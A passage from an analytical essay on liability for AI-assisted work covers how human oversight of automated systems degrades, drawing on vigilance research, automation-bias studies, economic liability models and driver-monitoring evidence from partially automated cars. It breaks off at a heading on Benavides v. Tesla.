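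On the other hand, the mock jurors rarely changed which side of a legal threshold a party fell on after learning how much money depended on it. That is mildly encouraging for conditional liability, which depends entirely on whether the user checked, although the experiment did not test that rule.

The model also assumes that both parties can pay in full, that there is only one developer, and that they cannot agree by contract who will pay. In practice, companies do try to reallocate liability. Some developers warn users to verify the output, which may reduce the developers' own responsibility. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise could commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement, since it would bear the cost.

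### Fixed duties as quasi-safe harbours

In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, Rachum-Twaig also rewards monitoring, but through a presumption of negligence. The presumption applies to anyone who neglects a duty to monitor a robot, build in an emergency brake, or support and patch it after sale. Compliance removes the presumption and protects against claims under certain other doctrines, including product liability, but a victim can still win by proving ordinary negligence. Rachum-Twaig therefore calls the duties "quasi-safe harbours".

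His monitoring duty relies more on machines than on human attention. He borrows the idea from cybersecurity, where software looks for departures from normal behaviour because defenders cannot list every attack in advance. Software could similarly raise an alarm when a robot behaves abnormally, and a second AI system might learn how a particular robot normally behaves and predict problems. The monitoring must not defeat the robot's purpose by blocking everything unexpected. It must also protect the privacy of people near the robot, for example by anonymising the data.

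The emergency brake lets whoever receives the alarm act on it, which could be the user on the spot or a developer who can shut the robot down remotely. Leaving the brake out could count as a design defect. The patching duty resembles a car recall, except that robots of the same model may learn different things after sale, so a fault in one may not exist in the others. The developer would have to draw statistical conclusions from the monitoring data or examine robots individually.

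These duties fall on whoever is best placed to carry them out, which may be the developer, a company that uses robots to serve customers, or the customer. For example, a spa that offers robot massages could monitor the robots more easily than its clients could. After an alarm, only the party best placed to prevent the harm would be liable for failing to prevent it.

#### Who bears the harm that remains

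The two schemes differ most after everyone has complied. Under conditional liability, the developer pays for harm that a proper check missed. Under Rachum-Twaig's proposal, the victim bears the loss unless they can prove negligence. In the doctor example, at an accuracy of 50%, 15 patients in 1,000 suffer failed operations despite the checks. The developer would owe them 300 in total under conditional liability and perhaps nothing under Rachum-Twaig's safe harbours.

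A compliant developer would therefore have less reason to improve its system beyond what the patching duty required. Rachum-Twaig accepts this because he doubts that developers can foresee or prevent much of the harm, and fears that strict liability would discourage them from making useful robots. His argument is stronger for behaviour that a robot learns after sale than for hallucinations, which developers can reduce by improving their data and testing, as De Chiara and colleagues assume. He does expect monitoring to make negligence easier to prove, because it creates a record of what each party knew and when. He also suggests that the developer or user might sometimes learn so much from monitoring that strict liability would become appropriate.

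Fixed duties can also become outdated. A duty to check every recommendation may be sensible when accuracy is 50%. At 98%, checking the recommendations for 1,000 patients would cost 139 and avoid about 26 in losses. A court applying the Hand formula could stop requiring these checks, but a user who needs a safe harbour would keep checking until someone changed the rule. A legislature could reduce this waste by tying the duty to measured accuracy or giving it an expiry date.

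### Whether such duties invite box-ticking

Both schemes reward users for being able to show that they checked, even if they checked badly. De Chiara and colleagues fix the quality of a check at m, but if doctors could choose it, they would often prefer a check that finds nothing. At an accuracy of 50%, a doctor protected by conditional liability gains 1,420 per 1,000 patients from genuine checks and 1,980 from equally expensive checks that never expose a hallucination, because these never stop an operation. Switching to the ineffective checks raises failed operations from 15 to 75.

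Quickly clicking a box marked "reviewed" would take even less effort. If a court accepted the click as checking, conditional liability would be almost the same as always making the developer pay. That is disappointing but tolerable, since the developer would still have a reason to improve the system. Accepting the click is more harmful under the safe harbours, because the user has done nothing useful and the victim must prove negligence against someone whose records look complete.

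Regulators face the same difficulty as courts. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that regulators can observe whether a company assigned and trained someone to oversee a system, but that this is weak evidence that the person could overrule it. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and so has a commercial interest in the question. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which people still appear to control a system but no longer do.

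#### Evidence of a real check

Time spent on a review is weak evidence that the user checked the work properly. A user who spent two seconds on a long file probably didn't review it, but one who spent much longer may still have missed what mattered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed a fault.

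How often the user overrules the system is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on software security, proposes comparing this rate with the system's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrules a fallible system is not reviewing it. In the doctor example, when accuracy is 50%, a genuine checker rejects a third of favourable recommendations and would go ten checks without a rejection only about 2% of the time. At 90%, a genuine checker rejects about 6%, and it takes about 67 checks without a rejection to raise the same suspicion. So this evidence becomes harder to gather as systems improve. A user can also fake it by rejecting recommendations at random.

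Recording when defects are found helps expose such faking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether defects in AI-generated work were found during human review, after it, or only once the work was in use. If reviewers find eight defects and ten more appear later, the reviewers caught at most 44%, and perhaps less, because some defects are never found.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. A doctor whose checks catch 80% of hallucinations should find about eight of ten planted ones, and would find three or fewer in less than one test in 1,000. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends testing reviewers this way over time and having them record their own judgment before they see the machine's. It also recommends keeping the test material secret and changing it regularly, since anyone who knows the test can prepare for it. The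 developer should not choose the planted errors by itself, because it escapes liability when users fail.

A legislature could require users to have recently passed such a test before they can shift liability, instead of accepting a record that they checked. Users would then have a reason to check well, which conditional liability alone does not give them. A hospital could arrange the tests for all its doctors, but a doctor working alone might pay more for the tests than for the checks. An insurer or professional body could run the tests for small users and spread the cost across its policyholders or members.

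## Users who are inattentive or trust the system too much

Users may fail such a test even when they have good reason to pass it. In the models described so far, a fixed amount of effort gives a user a check of fixed quality. In practice, people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely errs and to question its output.

### How long people can watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for brief, occasional signals missed more of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A legal duty that amounts to an instruction to pay attention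 may be just as ineffective.

Rare signals are also harder to catch. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, targets appeared in 2% to 36% of trials. People detected a larger share of the targets when there were more of them, though they also raised more false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling data. In one version of its experiment, labellers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets.

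The value of monitoring may therefore fall faster than a system's error rate. In the earlier example, an error does 1,000 of harm and the user catches 80% of errors, so each check prevents 8 of harm on average when the system errs once in 100 tasks. If the system improves to one error in 1,000 tasks, and the user catches only 40% of errors because they now rarely see one, each check prevents 0.4 on average. That is a 95% fall in the value of a check, compared with a 90% fall in the error rate.

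Psychologists still disagree about why performance declines. Tired watchers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or stop paying attention for a few moments. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions found that the ability to tell signals from their background usually fell. Researchers have since reanalysed a large recent study with a different method and found that lapses of attention better explained the apparent fall in this ability. The cause affects what liability can do. Liability for missed errors may make a reluctant user more willing to raise the alarm, but a user whose mind has wandered is not thinking about liability.

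Some critics argue that the decline in vigilance is caused by the dull, artificial tasks used in laboratories, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports similar failures in realistic studies of automated driving and in surveillance and military monitoring. Monitoring a reliable machine is also often as dull as the laboratory tasks.

### Trusting the machine's output

Engineers have known about these limits for decades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that nobody can watch for unlikely faults for much more than half an hour, so automatic alarms have to do it, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. She also pointed out that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

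Researchers later distinguished complacency, in which people watch a reliable machine too little, from automation bias, in which they give its output too much weight. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission). A 2010 review of the evidence by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both complacency and bias occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

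Automation bias persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them.

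### When people and AI decide together

A duty to monitor is based on the assumption that a system performs better when a person watches it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is the broadest test of that assumption. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

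Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, adding its advice raised their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

In one study described in the meta-analysis, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. People who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%, because they overruled it when it was right more often than when it was wrong. Another AI in the study was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

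Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only a small part of their work.

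These averages are evidence against laws that put a person in charge of every decision by a system that is better than the person. They are weaker evidence about users who intervene only when something is obviously wrong, such as a robot driving towards a visitor. The losses in these experiments are consistent with false alarms, in which users overrule a correct system, outnumbering useful corrections.

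The experiments may also underestimate what users can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. The typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials, and only ten papers included feedback telling participants whether they had been right. When participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, people and AI together beat the better of the two by about 0.3. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by about as much. The first estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback. The results still suggest that users who quickly learn about their mistakes, as a warehouse worker does after a collision, may monitor better than users who learn of them years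 later or never.

### What stronger incentives can cure

People sometimes accept a machine's output because checking it is not worth the effort to them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this choice. If the AI is right with probability P(AI), the user would be right with probability P(H), solving the problem costs the user effort λ, and the user's payoff differs by S between a right and a wrong answer, the user accepts the AI's answer when

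P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/S.

Suppose a user who makes the effort to work out an answer would be right 85% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The effort costs 2, and a wrong answer leaves the user 20 worse off than a right one. The user accepts the AI's answer because the extra five percentage points are worth only 1. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, but it is efficient if nobody else is affected. If a wrong answer also costs other people 80, the effort is worth 5 to society, and accepting the AI's answer becomes inefficient. Liability is well suited to this kind of neglect because a user liable for the 80 would make the effort.

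To test incentives, Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, participants could accept the AI's answer or work out their own. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had chosen to work out the answer themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, but its bonus was 6 pence and applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

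| Payment | AI's answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI, but only the targeted one improved accuracy, and only slightly. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people classify better than the AI, and from 81.4% to 87.1% on those the AI classifies better, but slightly lowered it where the two were about equal. The bonus on every image encouraged people to submit the AI's answer while claiming to have worked it out themselves. People claimed to have worked out an answer that matched the AI's 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of those matches were probably honest agreement, but several participants admitted to pretending for the money. A rule that rewards users for checking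 everything, regardless of risk, may produce the same pretence.

Money also helps people stay alert, within limits. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) found in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* that continuous rewards and penalties improved overall performance but did not stop it from declining over time. The prospect of a later reward could lessen the decline. *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* describes a task lasting two hours and 20 minutes in which payments improved accuracy and speed when people were tired but not when they were fresh, which suggests that tired people still had some attention to spare.

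Liability threatens a loss, which may motivate users more effectively than a promised reward. *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* reports a stronger response to losses in experiments that included a ten-minute vigilance task. But the participants knew that their payment depended on the next few minutes. An employee watching a robot faces a small chance of a lawsuit years later, and the employer will usually pay the damages. The employer's liability can still lead it to shorten shifts and improve equipment, even if the employee never thinks about liability.

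Incentives work poorly when users have mistaken beliefs. In the example where a check costs 5, catches 80% of errors and prevents 1,000 of harm for each error caught, a system that errs once in 100 tasks is worth checking. A user who thinks it errs once in 200 tasks values the check at only 4 and skips it. Doubling the damages would make this user check, but it would also make a well-informed user check a system that errs once in 250 tasks, where a check prevents an average of only 3.2 of harm. A user who believes that the system never errs will not check it, however high the damages are.

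Incentives also cannot help users who try to check but do not know how. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that the 36 people who missed hidden defects while overseeing an AI agent sometimes misread the evidence they did produce. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Higher damages might have made them run more tests of the same kind.

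### Attention that falls as autonomy rises

Better automation gives users less to do, so they pay less attention. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) build a liability model around this effect in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*. A monopoly developer sets the price of its system and chooses how often it can operate without a person. When the system cannot operate alone, the user has to intervene, and an inattentive user's response falls somewhere between the right one and a habitual one.

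For example, suppose the right response to an obstacle is to brake with a force of 10, and the driver's habitual response is a force of 2. A driver paying half attention brakes with a force of 6. If harm is proportional to the square of the shortfall, raising attention to three quarters halves the shortfall from 4 to 2 and cuts the harm by three quarters.

In the paper's numerical example, every intervention takes 40 units of effort from the user. The harm from each intervention rises with the system's autonomy, because a user who seldom intervenes is less alert.

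| Autonomy | Chance of intervention | Harm per intervention | Development cost | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Low | 60% | 20 | 5 | 5 + 0.6 × (40 + 20) = 41 |
| High | 20% | 30 | 25 | 25 + 0.2 × (40 + 30) = 39 |

High autonomy is best for society, even though its users respond worst when they have to intervene. It lowers expected harm from 10, the level with no system, to 6. Low autonomy raises expected harm to 12, so it is better than no system only because it saves effort.

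A quarter of users are "naive", meaning they do not realize their inattention can cause harm. They value the system only for the effort it saves, so they will pay up to 0.4 × 40 = 16 for low autonomy and 0.8 × 40 = 32 for high autonomy. The other three quarters are "sophisticated" and take the harm into account. To sell to everyone, the developer has to charge a price that the naive users will pay.

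| Autonomy | Price | Profit without developer liability | Profit under strict developer liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 16 − 5 = 11 | 16 − 5 − 12 = −1 |
| High | 32 | 32 − 25 = 7 | 32 − 25 − 6 = 1 |

Without liability, the developer prefers low autonomy. High autonomy costs 20 more to develop but raises the price by only 16, because naive users pay nothing extra for the reduction in harm. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, high autonomy also saves it 6 in damages, so the total gain of 22 exceeds the extra cost of 20.

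But strict liability also gives the developer a reason to price out naive users. A sophisticated user bears 50 in effort and harm without the system, but only 8 in effort with a high-autonomy system whose developer pays for the harm, so will pay up to 42 for it. If the developer charges 42, it loses the naive users, who are a quarter of its customers, but earns 0.75 × (42 − 6) − 25 = 2 instead of 1. The naive users continue to do everything themselves, at a cost to society of 50 each.

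Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that policymakers face a trade-off between making systems more autonomous and getting more people to use them. With these numbers, strict liability achieves neither, because the developer would choose the high price and low autonomy. Sophisticated users would pay 26 for that system, and the developer would earn 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5, more than from any other choice. The total social cost would be 44.5, compared with 41 when the developer has no liability. Splitting the damages does not help either. At the low price, the developer prefers high autonomy only if it bears more than two thirds of the harm. It would then earn less than 3, so it would again choose the high price and low autonomy.

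The profit of 11 without liability is also slightly too high. Sophisticated users would pay only 14 for low autonomy, because they know it makes them more dangerous. To sell to everyone, the developer would have to charge 14 and would earn 9, still more than the 7 from high autonomy. This complication does not arise under the general model's assumption that expected harm falls steadily as autonomy rises.

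Informing the naive users would solve the problem in this example. If everyone understood the harm, everyone would pay 36 for high autonomy and 14 for low autonomy, even with no developer liability. The developer would earn 11 from high autonomy and 9 from low autonomy, so it would choose high autonomy. Obidzinski and Oytana mention that a developer might educate its own customers for this reason, though here it would gain only 2 by doing so.

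In an extension of the model, all users know their limits and can make an effort to be more attentive. The best rule is then to place no liability on the developer. Users who bear all the harm make the efficient effort, and they pay more for a system that reduces the harm, so the developer also invests efficiently. Liability affects attention less when the system is more autonomous, because users expect to intervene less often. The extension cannot include naive users, who would see no reason to make an effort, and neither version covers negligence or how often people use the system.

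### Users who overestimate an adviser

Unlike the naive users in that model, who misjudge themselves, those in Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, misjudge the machine. A monopoly developer sells a system that predicts, for example, whether a patient has a disease. If the prediction favours a risky treatment, the doctor can make an effort to find out whether this patient would benefit from it. This effort serves a similar purpose to checking the prediction directly, because a doctor who finds that the patient would not benefit does not treat, and so avoids the harm from a wrong prediction.

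When users are unbiased, the best rule makes them pay for all the harm. They then make the efficient effort, and the system's price reflects the full value of its accuracy, so the developer chooses the efficient level of accuracy. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, by contrast, buyers cannot see improvements in accuracy, so the developer has no reason to invest in them if the user always pays.

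Suppose the system's favourable predictions are right 80% of the time, a mistaken treatment causes 100 units of harm, and a thorough effort would rule out half of the mistaken treatments. The effort prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units of expected harm. A doctor who believes the system is right 90% of the time thinks the effort prevents only 5 units, and so does too little.

Overestimating a system's accuracy also leads the developer to spend too much or too little on improving it, depending on how users' estimates respond to real improvements. If raising true accuracy from 80% to 81% raises a doctor's estimate from 90% to 92%, the doctor will pay for an improvement twice as large as the real one, so the developer spends too much. If the doctor is already almost certain that the system is right, a real improvement barely changes the estimate, so the developer spends too little.

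When accuracy is too high, making the developer pay part of the damages can increase the user's effort. If the developer takes on 10% of the damages, the doctor's estimate of what effort saves at first falls from 5 to 4.5. But the developer now has less reason to invest in accuracy, because only real improvements reduce its own share of the damages. It also knows that a more accurate system would make the doctor less careful. If it therefore lowers accuracy from 80% to 79%, the doctor's estimate of accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. Effort then seems to save 0.12 × 0.5 × 90 = 5.4, so the doctor works harder than when liable for all the damages.

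This result requires the second effect to be larger than the first and the system to be more accurate than is worth paying for, whereas people usually complain that systems are not accurate enough. When accuracy is too low, developer liability has an ambiguous effect. It gives the developer a direct reason to improve the system, but the developer also expects a better system to make users careless at its expense. Sharing liability can therefore be better than full user liability when users overestimate accuracy, but a legislature would have to know a good deal about users' beliefs to choose the right shares.

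Overestimating accuracy matters more as systems improve. A user who believes that a 90% accurate system is 91% accurate underestimates its error rate by a tenth, while one who believes that a 98% accurate system is 99% accurate underestimates it by half. A monopoly developer has no reason to correct such beliefs, because they raise the price it can charge, but a competitor might have a reason to.

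### Remedies other than liability

Breaks are among the oldest remedies, and the evidence for them is good. In one early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. Longer rests cost more because someone else has to take over. If two people take half-hour turns watching and neither has other useful work to do between turns, each check costs twice as much in wages. In the example where a check costs 5, this would raise the break-even error rate from 0.625% to 1.25%, unless the rested watchers also caught more errors.

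An alarm can replace watching when a machine can recognize the fault. Bainbridge recommended alarms for any rare event that people must notice quickly, and even alarms on the alarms, but she warned that too many flashing lights confuse people. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to recover. Where stopping is cheap and simple, she thought the system should shut itself down. An attention alarm instead warns users who have looked away. It interrupts them as Mackworth's telephone call did, but, like an eye tracker, it cannot detect a wandering mind. Requiring users to keep a written log does not ensure attention because, as Bainbridge noted, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

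Planted errors test users and can also help them stay alert, because they make errors less rare and, if users learn the result each time, provide feedback. But a user who catches 80% of planted errors when one item in ten contains one will probably catch a smaller share in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, so a court or insurer should treat the test result as an upper estimate. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling users that some errors are tests, and identifying each one afterwards, should reduce that risk.

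*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for signs that oversight is weakening, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. It also recommends training users in the kinds of error to expect, and choosing reviewers who do not gain from approving the output. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on how much a robot delivers would be a poor choice for deciding when it should stop.

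Users can also decide for themselves before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces overreliance. It also notes that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the output is much easier than solving the problem alone. Deciding first uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for the small share of cases where an error would be very harmful.

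### Skills that fade

A person who only supervises gradually loses the ability to take over. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may now perform like an inexperienced operator, and will have to take control when something unusual has gone wrong. Knowledge also fades, and classroom teaching without practice does little to preserve it.

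She proposed letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. Neither can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies as well as particular responses. Her last irony was that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by controlling the process manually, and that later generations would lack those skills.

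Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas, a kind of growth in the bowel, after routine exposure to AI. If monitoring includes enough real work to maintain the user's skill, the efficient amount of it may therefore be higher than a count of today's errors suggests. Monitoring that consists only of watching a screen may not include enough.

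Bauer considers how a firm could prove to its clients that it has preserved such skills. It could promise to pay them whenever an AI error gets past its staff. Suppose the AI fails in 1% of jobs and the promised payment is 10,000. If the staff catch 80% of failures, the promise costs the firm 20 per job on average, and if they catch only 40%, it costs 60. A skilled firm can therefore afford a promise that an unskilled one cannot. But if both firms insure the whole payment and the insurer charges each of them 40, the promise costs them the same and no longer shows which firm is skilled. Bauer concludes that an insured promise signals skill only to the extent that the insurer audits the firm, for example by inspecting training logs, drills and staff rosters.

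### Users who trust the system too little

Users can also rely on a system too little. Obidzinski and Oytana cite a study suggesting that radiologists make too little use of AI predictions, though another they cite found no significant bias towards or against an algorithm among child-protection workers. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants with no bonus accepted the AI's answer for only 73% of the images on which it was better than people. The share was 30% when there was a bonus on every image.

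Distrust reverses some of the conclusions of the 2025 model. A fully liable user who underestimates a system's accuracy makes too much effort and may refuse to buy a system that would reduce harm. If enough users refuse, the developer may never produce the system. Raising the user's liability further would increase the excess effort.

Liability can itself cause distrust if courts punish users more for following wrong advice than for rejecting right advice. Suppose an AI's advice is right 80% of the time, and either mistake causes $100 of harm. The expected harm is $20 if a doctor follows the advice and $80 if the doctor rejects it. But suppose the doctor must pay $100 for following wrong advice and, on average, only $20 for rejecting right advice, because rejection looks like ordinary caution. The doctor's expected liability is then $20 for following the advice and $16 for rejecting it, so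 the doctor will reject it. Users with a duty to monitor should therefore be liable for careless interventions as well as missed errors.

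## Drivers who must supervise a car that drives itself

Drivers are probably the largest group with a duty to monitor an autonomous system. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers (IIHS, 2024). If such a car hits someone, the law usually treats the person behind the wheel as its driver, even if the software controlled every movement.

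### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Three of these levels divide the work of watching differently between the driver and the car.

| Arrangement | Who watches the road | What the person in the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation (Level 2) | The driver | Watch throughout and step in unprompted |
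| Conditional automation (Level 3) | The system | Take over when the system asks |
| Driverless service (Level 4) | The system | Nothing, within the area or conditions it was built for |

A car's automation level depends on who has to watch, not on how well the software drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive across a city, but it is a Level 2 system because the driver remains responsible for the whole trip. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) explains that Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 and carry no driver. A Level 2 system can therefore improve for years without changing the driver's duty, even though each hour of watching prevents less harm.

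At Level 3, the driver's duty is to respond to an alarm rather than to notice a fault. This suits human attention better, but the system must recognise early enough that it is about to fail. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites research in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. At 60 mph, a car travels almost 700 metres in 25.7 seconds.

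### What drivers do while the car steers

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that each followed drivers for a month. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. In two of the three groups, this distraction increased in the second half of the month. In the third, drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

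The third group had the newest software, including updated attention reminders, but the researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove more on highways, so the study can't show whether the update helped. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they chose easy stretches of road, some of the extra distraction might have happened even without the system.

In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation borrowed a Tesla Model 3. The car monitored attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no force for a short time, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only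 72 escalated beyond the first reminder. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to stop a reminder by nudging the wheel. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more in the seconds around each reminder. A court that saw only the fall in escalations might conclude that these drivers were becoming more careful. The reminders were also poor evidence of carelessness, since in about half of them the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

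#### Cameras that watch the driver

A camera pointed at the driver's eyes is harder to evade, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that drivers can still do it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that killed three people in total. In each, a Ford using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

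The car's screen distracted the San Antonio driver. He kept glancing at the road, too briefly to see the stopped car, and each glance reset the timer that would have triggered a warning. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using her phone, and was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Ford's camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

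NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both crashes, and found that each driver had an adequate opportunity to see the hazard. The emergency braking available at the time probably could not have avoided a stationary car at night at that speed, so in the last few seconds only the drivers could have prevented the crashes. Ford could have reduced the risk long before the crashes, and NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up short distractions over time and detect a phone in the driver's line of sight.

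#### Taking over in time

Drivers who do notice a hazard still need time to deal with it. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads, and kept the 6,206 that were not planned turns, lane changes or stops. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the shortest time to a collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, in which time the Ford in San Antonio would have covered 40 metres.

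These figures show that a driver who waits until the system has clearly failed may have waited too long. They don't show that taking over is dangerous, because a closing gap is what prompts drivers to take over. They may also overstate how well people monitor, since they leave out drivers who never noticed the hazard and so never took over.

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

There is little evidence that partial automation prevents many crashes, a benefit that might justify some inattention. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), studied Nissans and BMWs with different combinations of features. Among Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking cut claims for damage to other people's vehicles by 8%. Adding lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front,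 brought no further reduction. Among BMWs and Minis, claims fell by 13% with warning and braking and by 25% with adaptive cruise control as well, but partial automation again brought no statistically significant further reduction.

Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps in places where nobody uses partial automation, which could hide a benefit on motorways. So Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined police-reported crashes of the kinds that partial automation might prevent. Rogues with warning and braking had a 49% lower rate of front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with none of these features. The rate was 54% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with partial automation.

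The last figure may not reflect a benefit of the system, because Cicchino found the same advantage on slow roads, where drivers have little use for it. Better headlights on the more expensive cars probably explained part of the advantage, since the differences were largest in the dark. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which the car left its lane. None of these data show whether drivers had switched the system on. The cars are also old now, and IIHS acknowledges that newer systems may do better.

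Newer studies mostly strengthen the case for features that act only in an emergency. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance Claims* (2026) reports that the fullest package on Mazdas cut claims by up to 39%. Emergency braking alone cut property damage claims by 13%, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The packages did not include lane centring, so these results are limited evidence about partial automation. *AI at the Wheel*, a study of every registered car in Texas over nine years, finds that driver-assistance systems cut the risk of an accident by 11% to 14%, but it also covers such systems in general, not partial automation specifically.

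Emergency braking leaves the driver's work unchanged, while partial automation takes over most of it but still requires the driver to keep watching. A liability rule that made developers pay for the inattention their systems encourage would therefore mainly affect partial automation, which nobody has shown to improve safety.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

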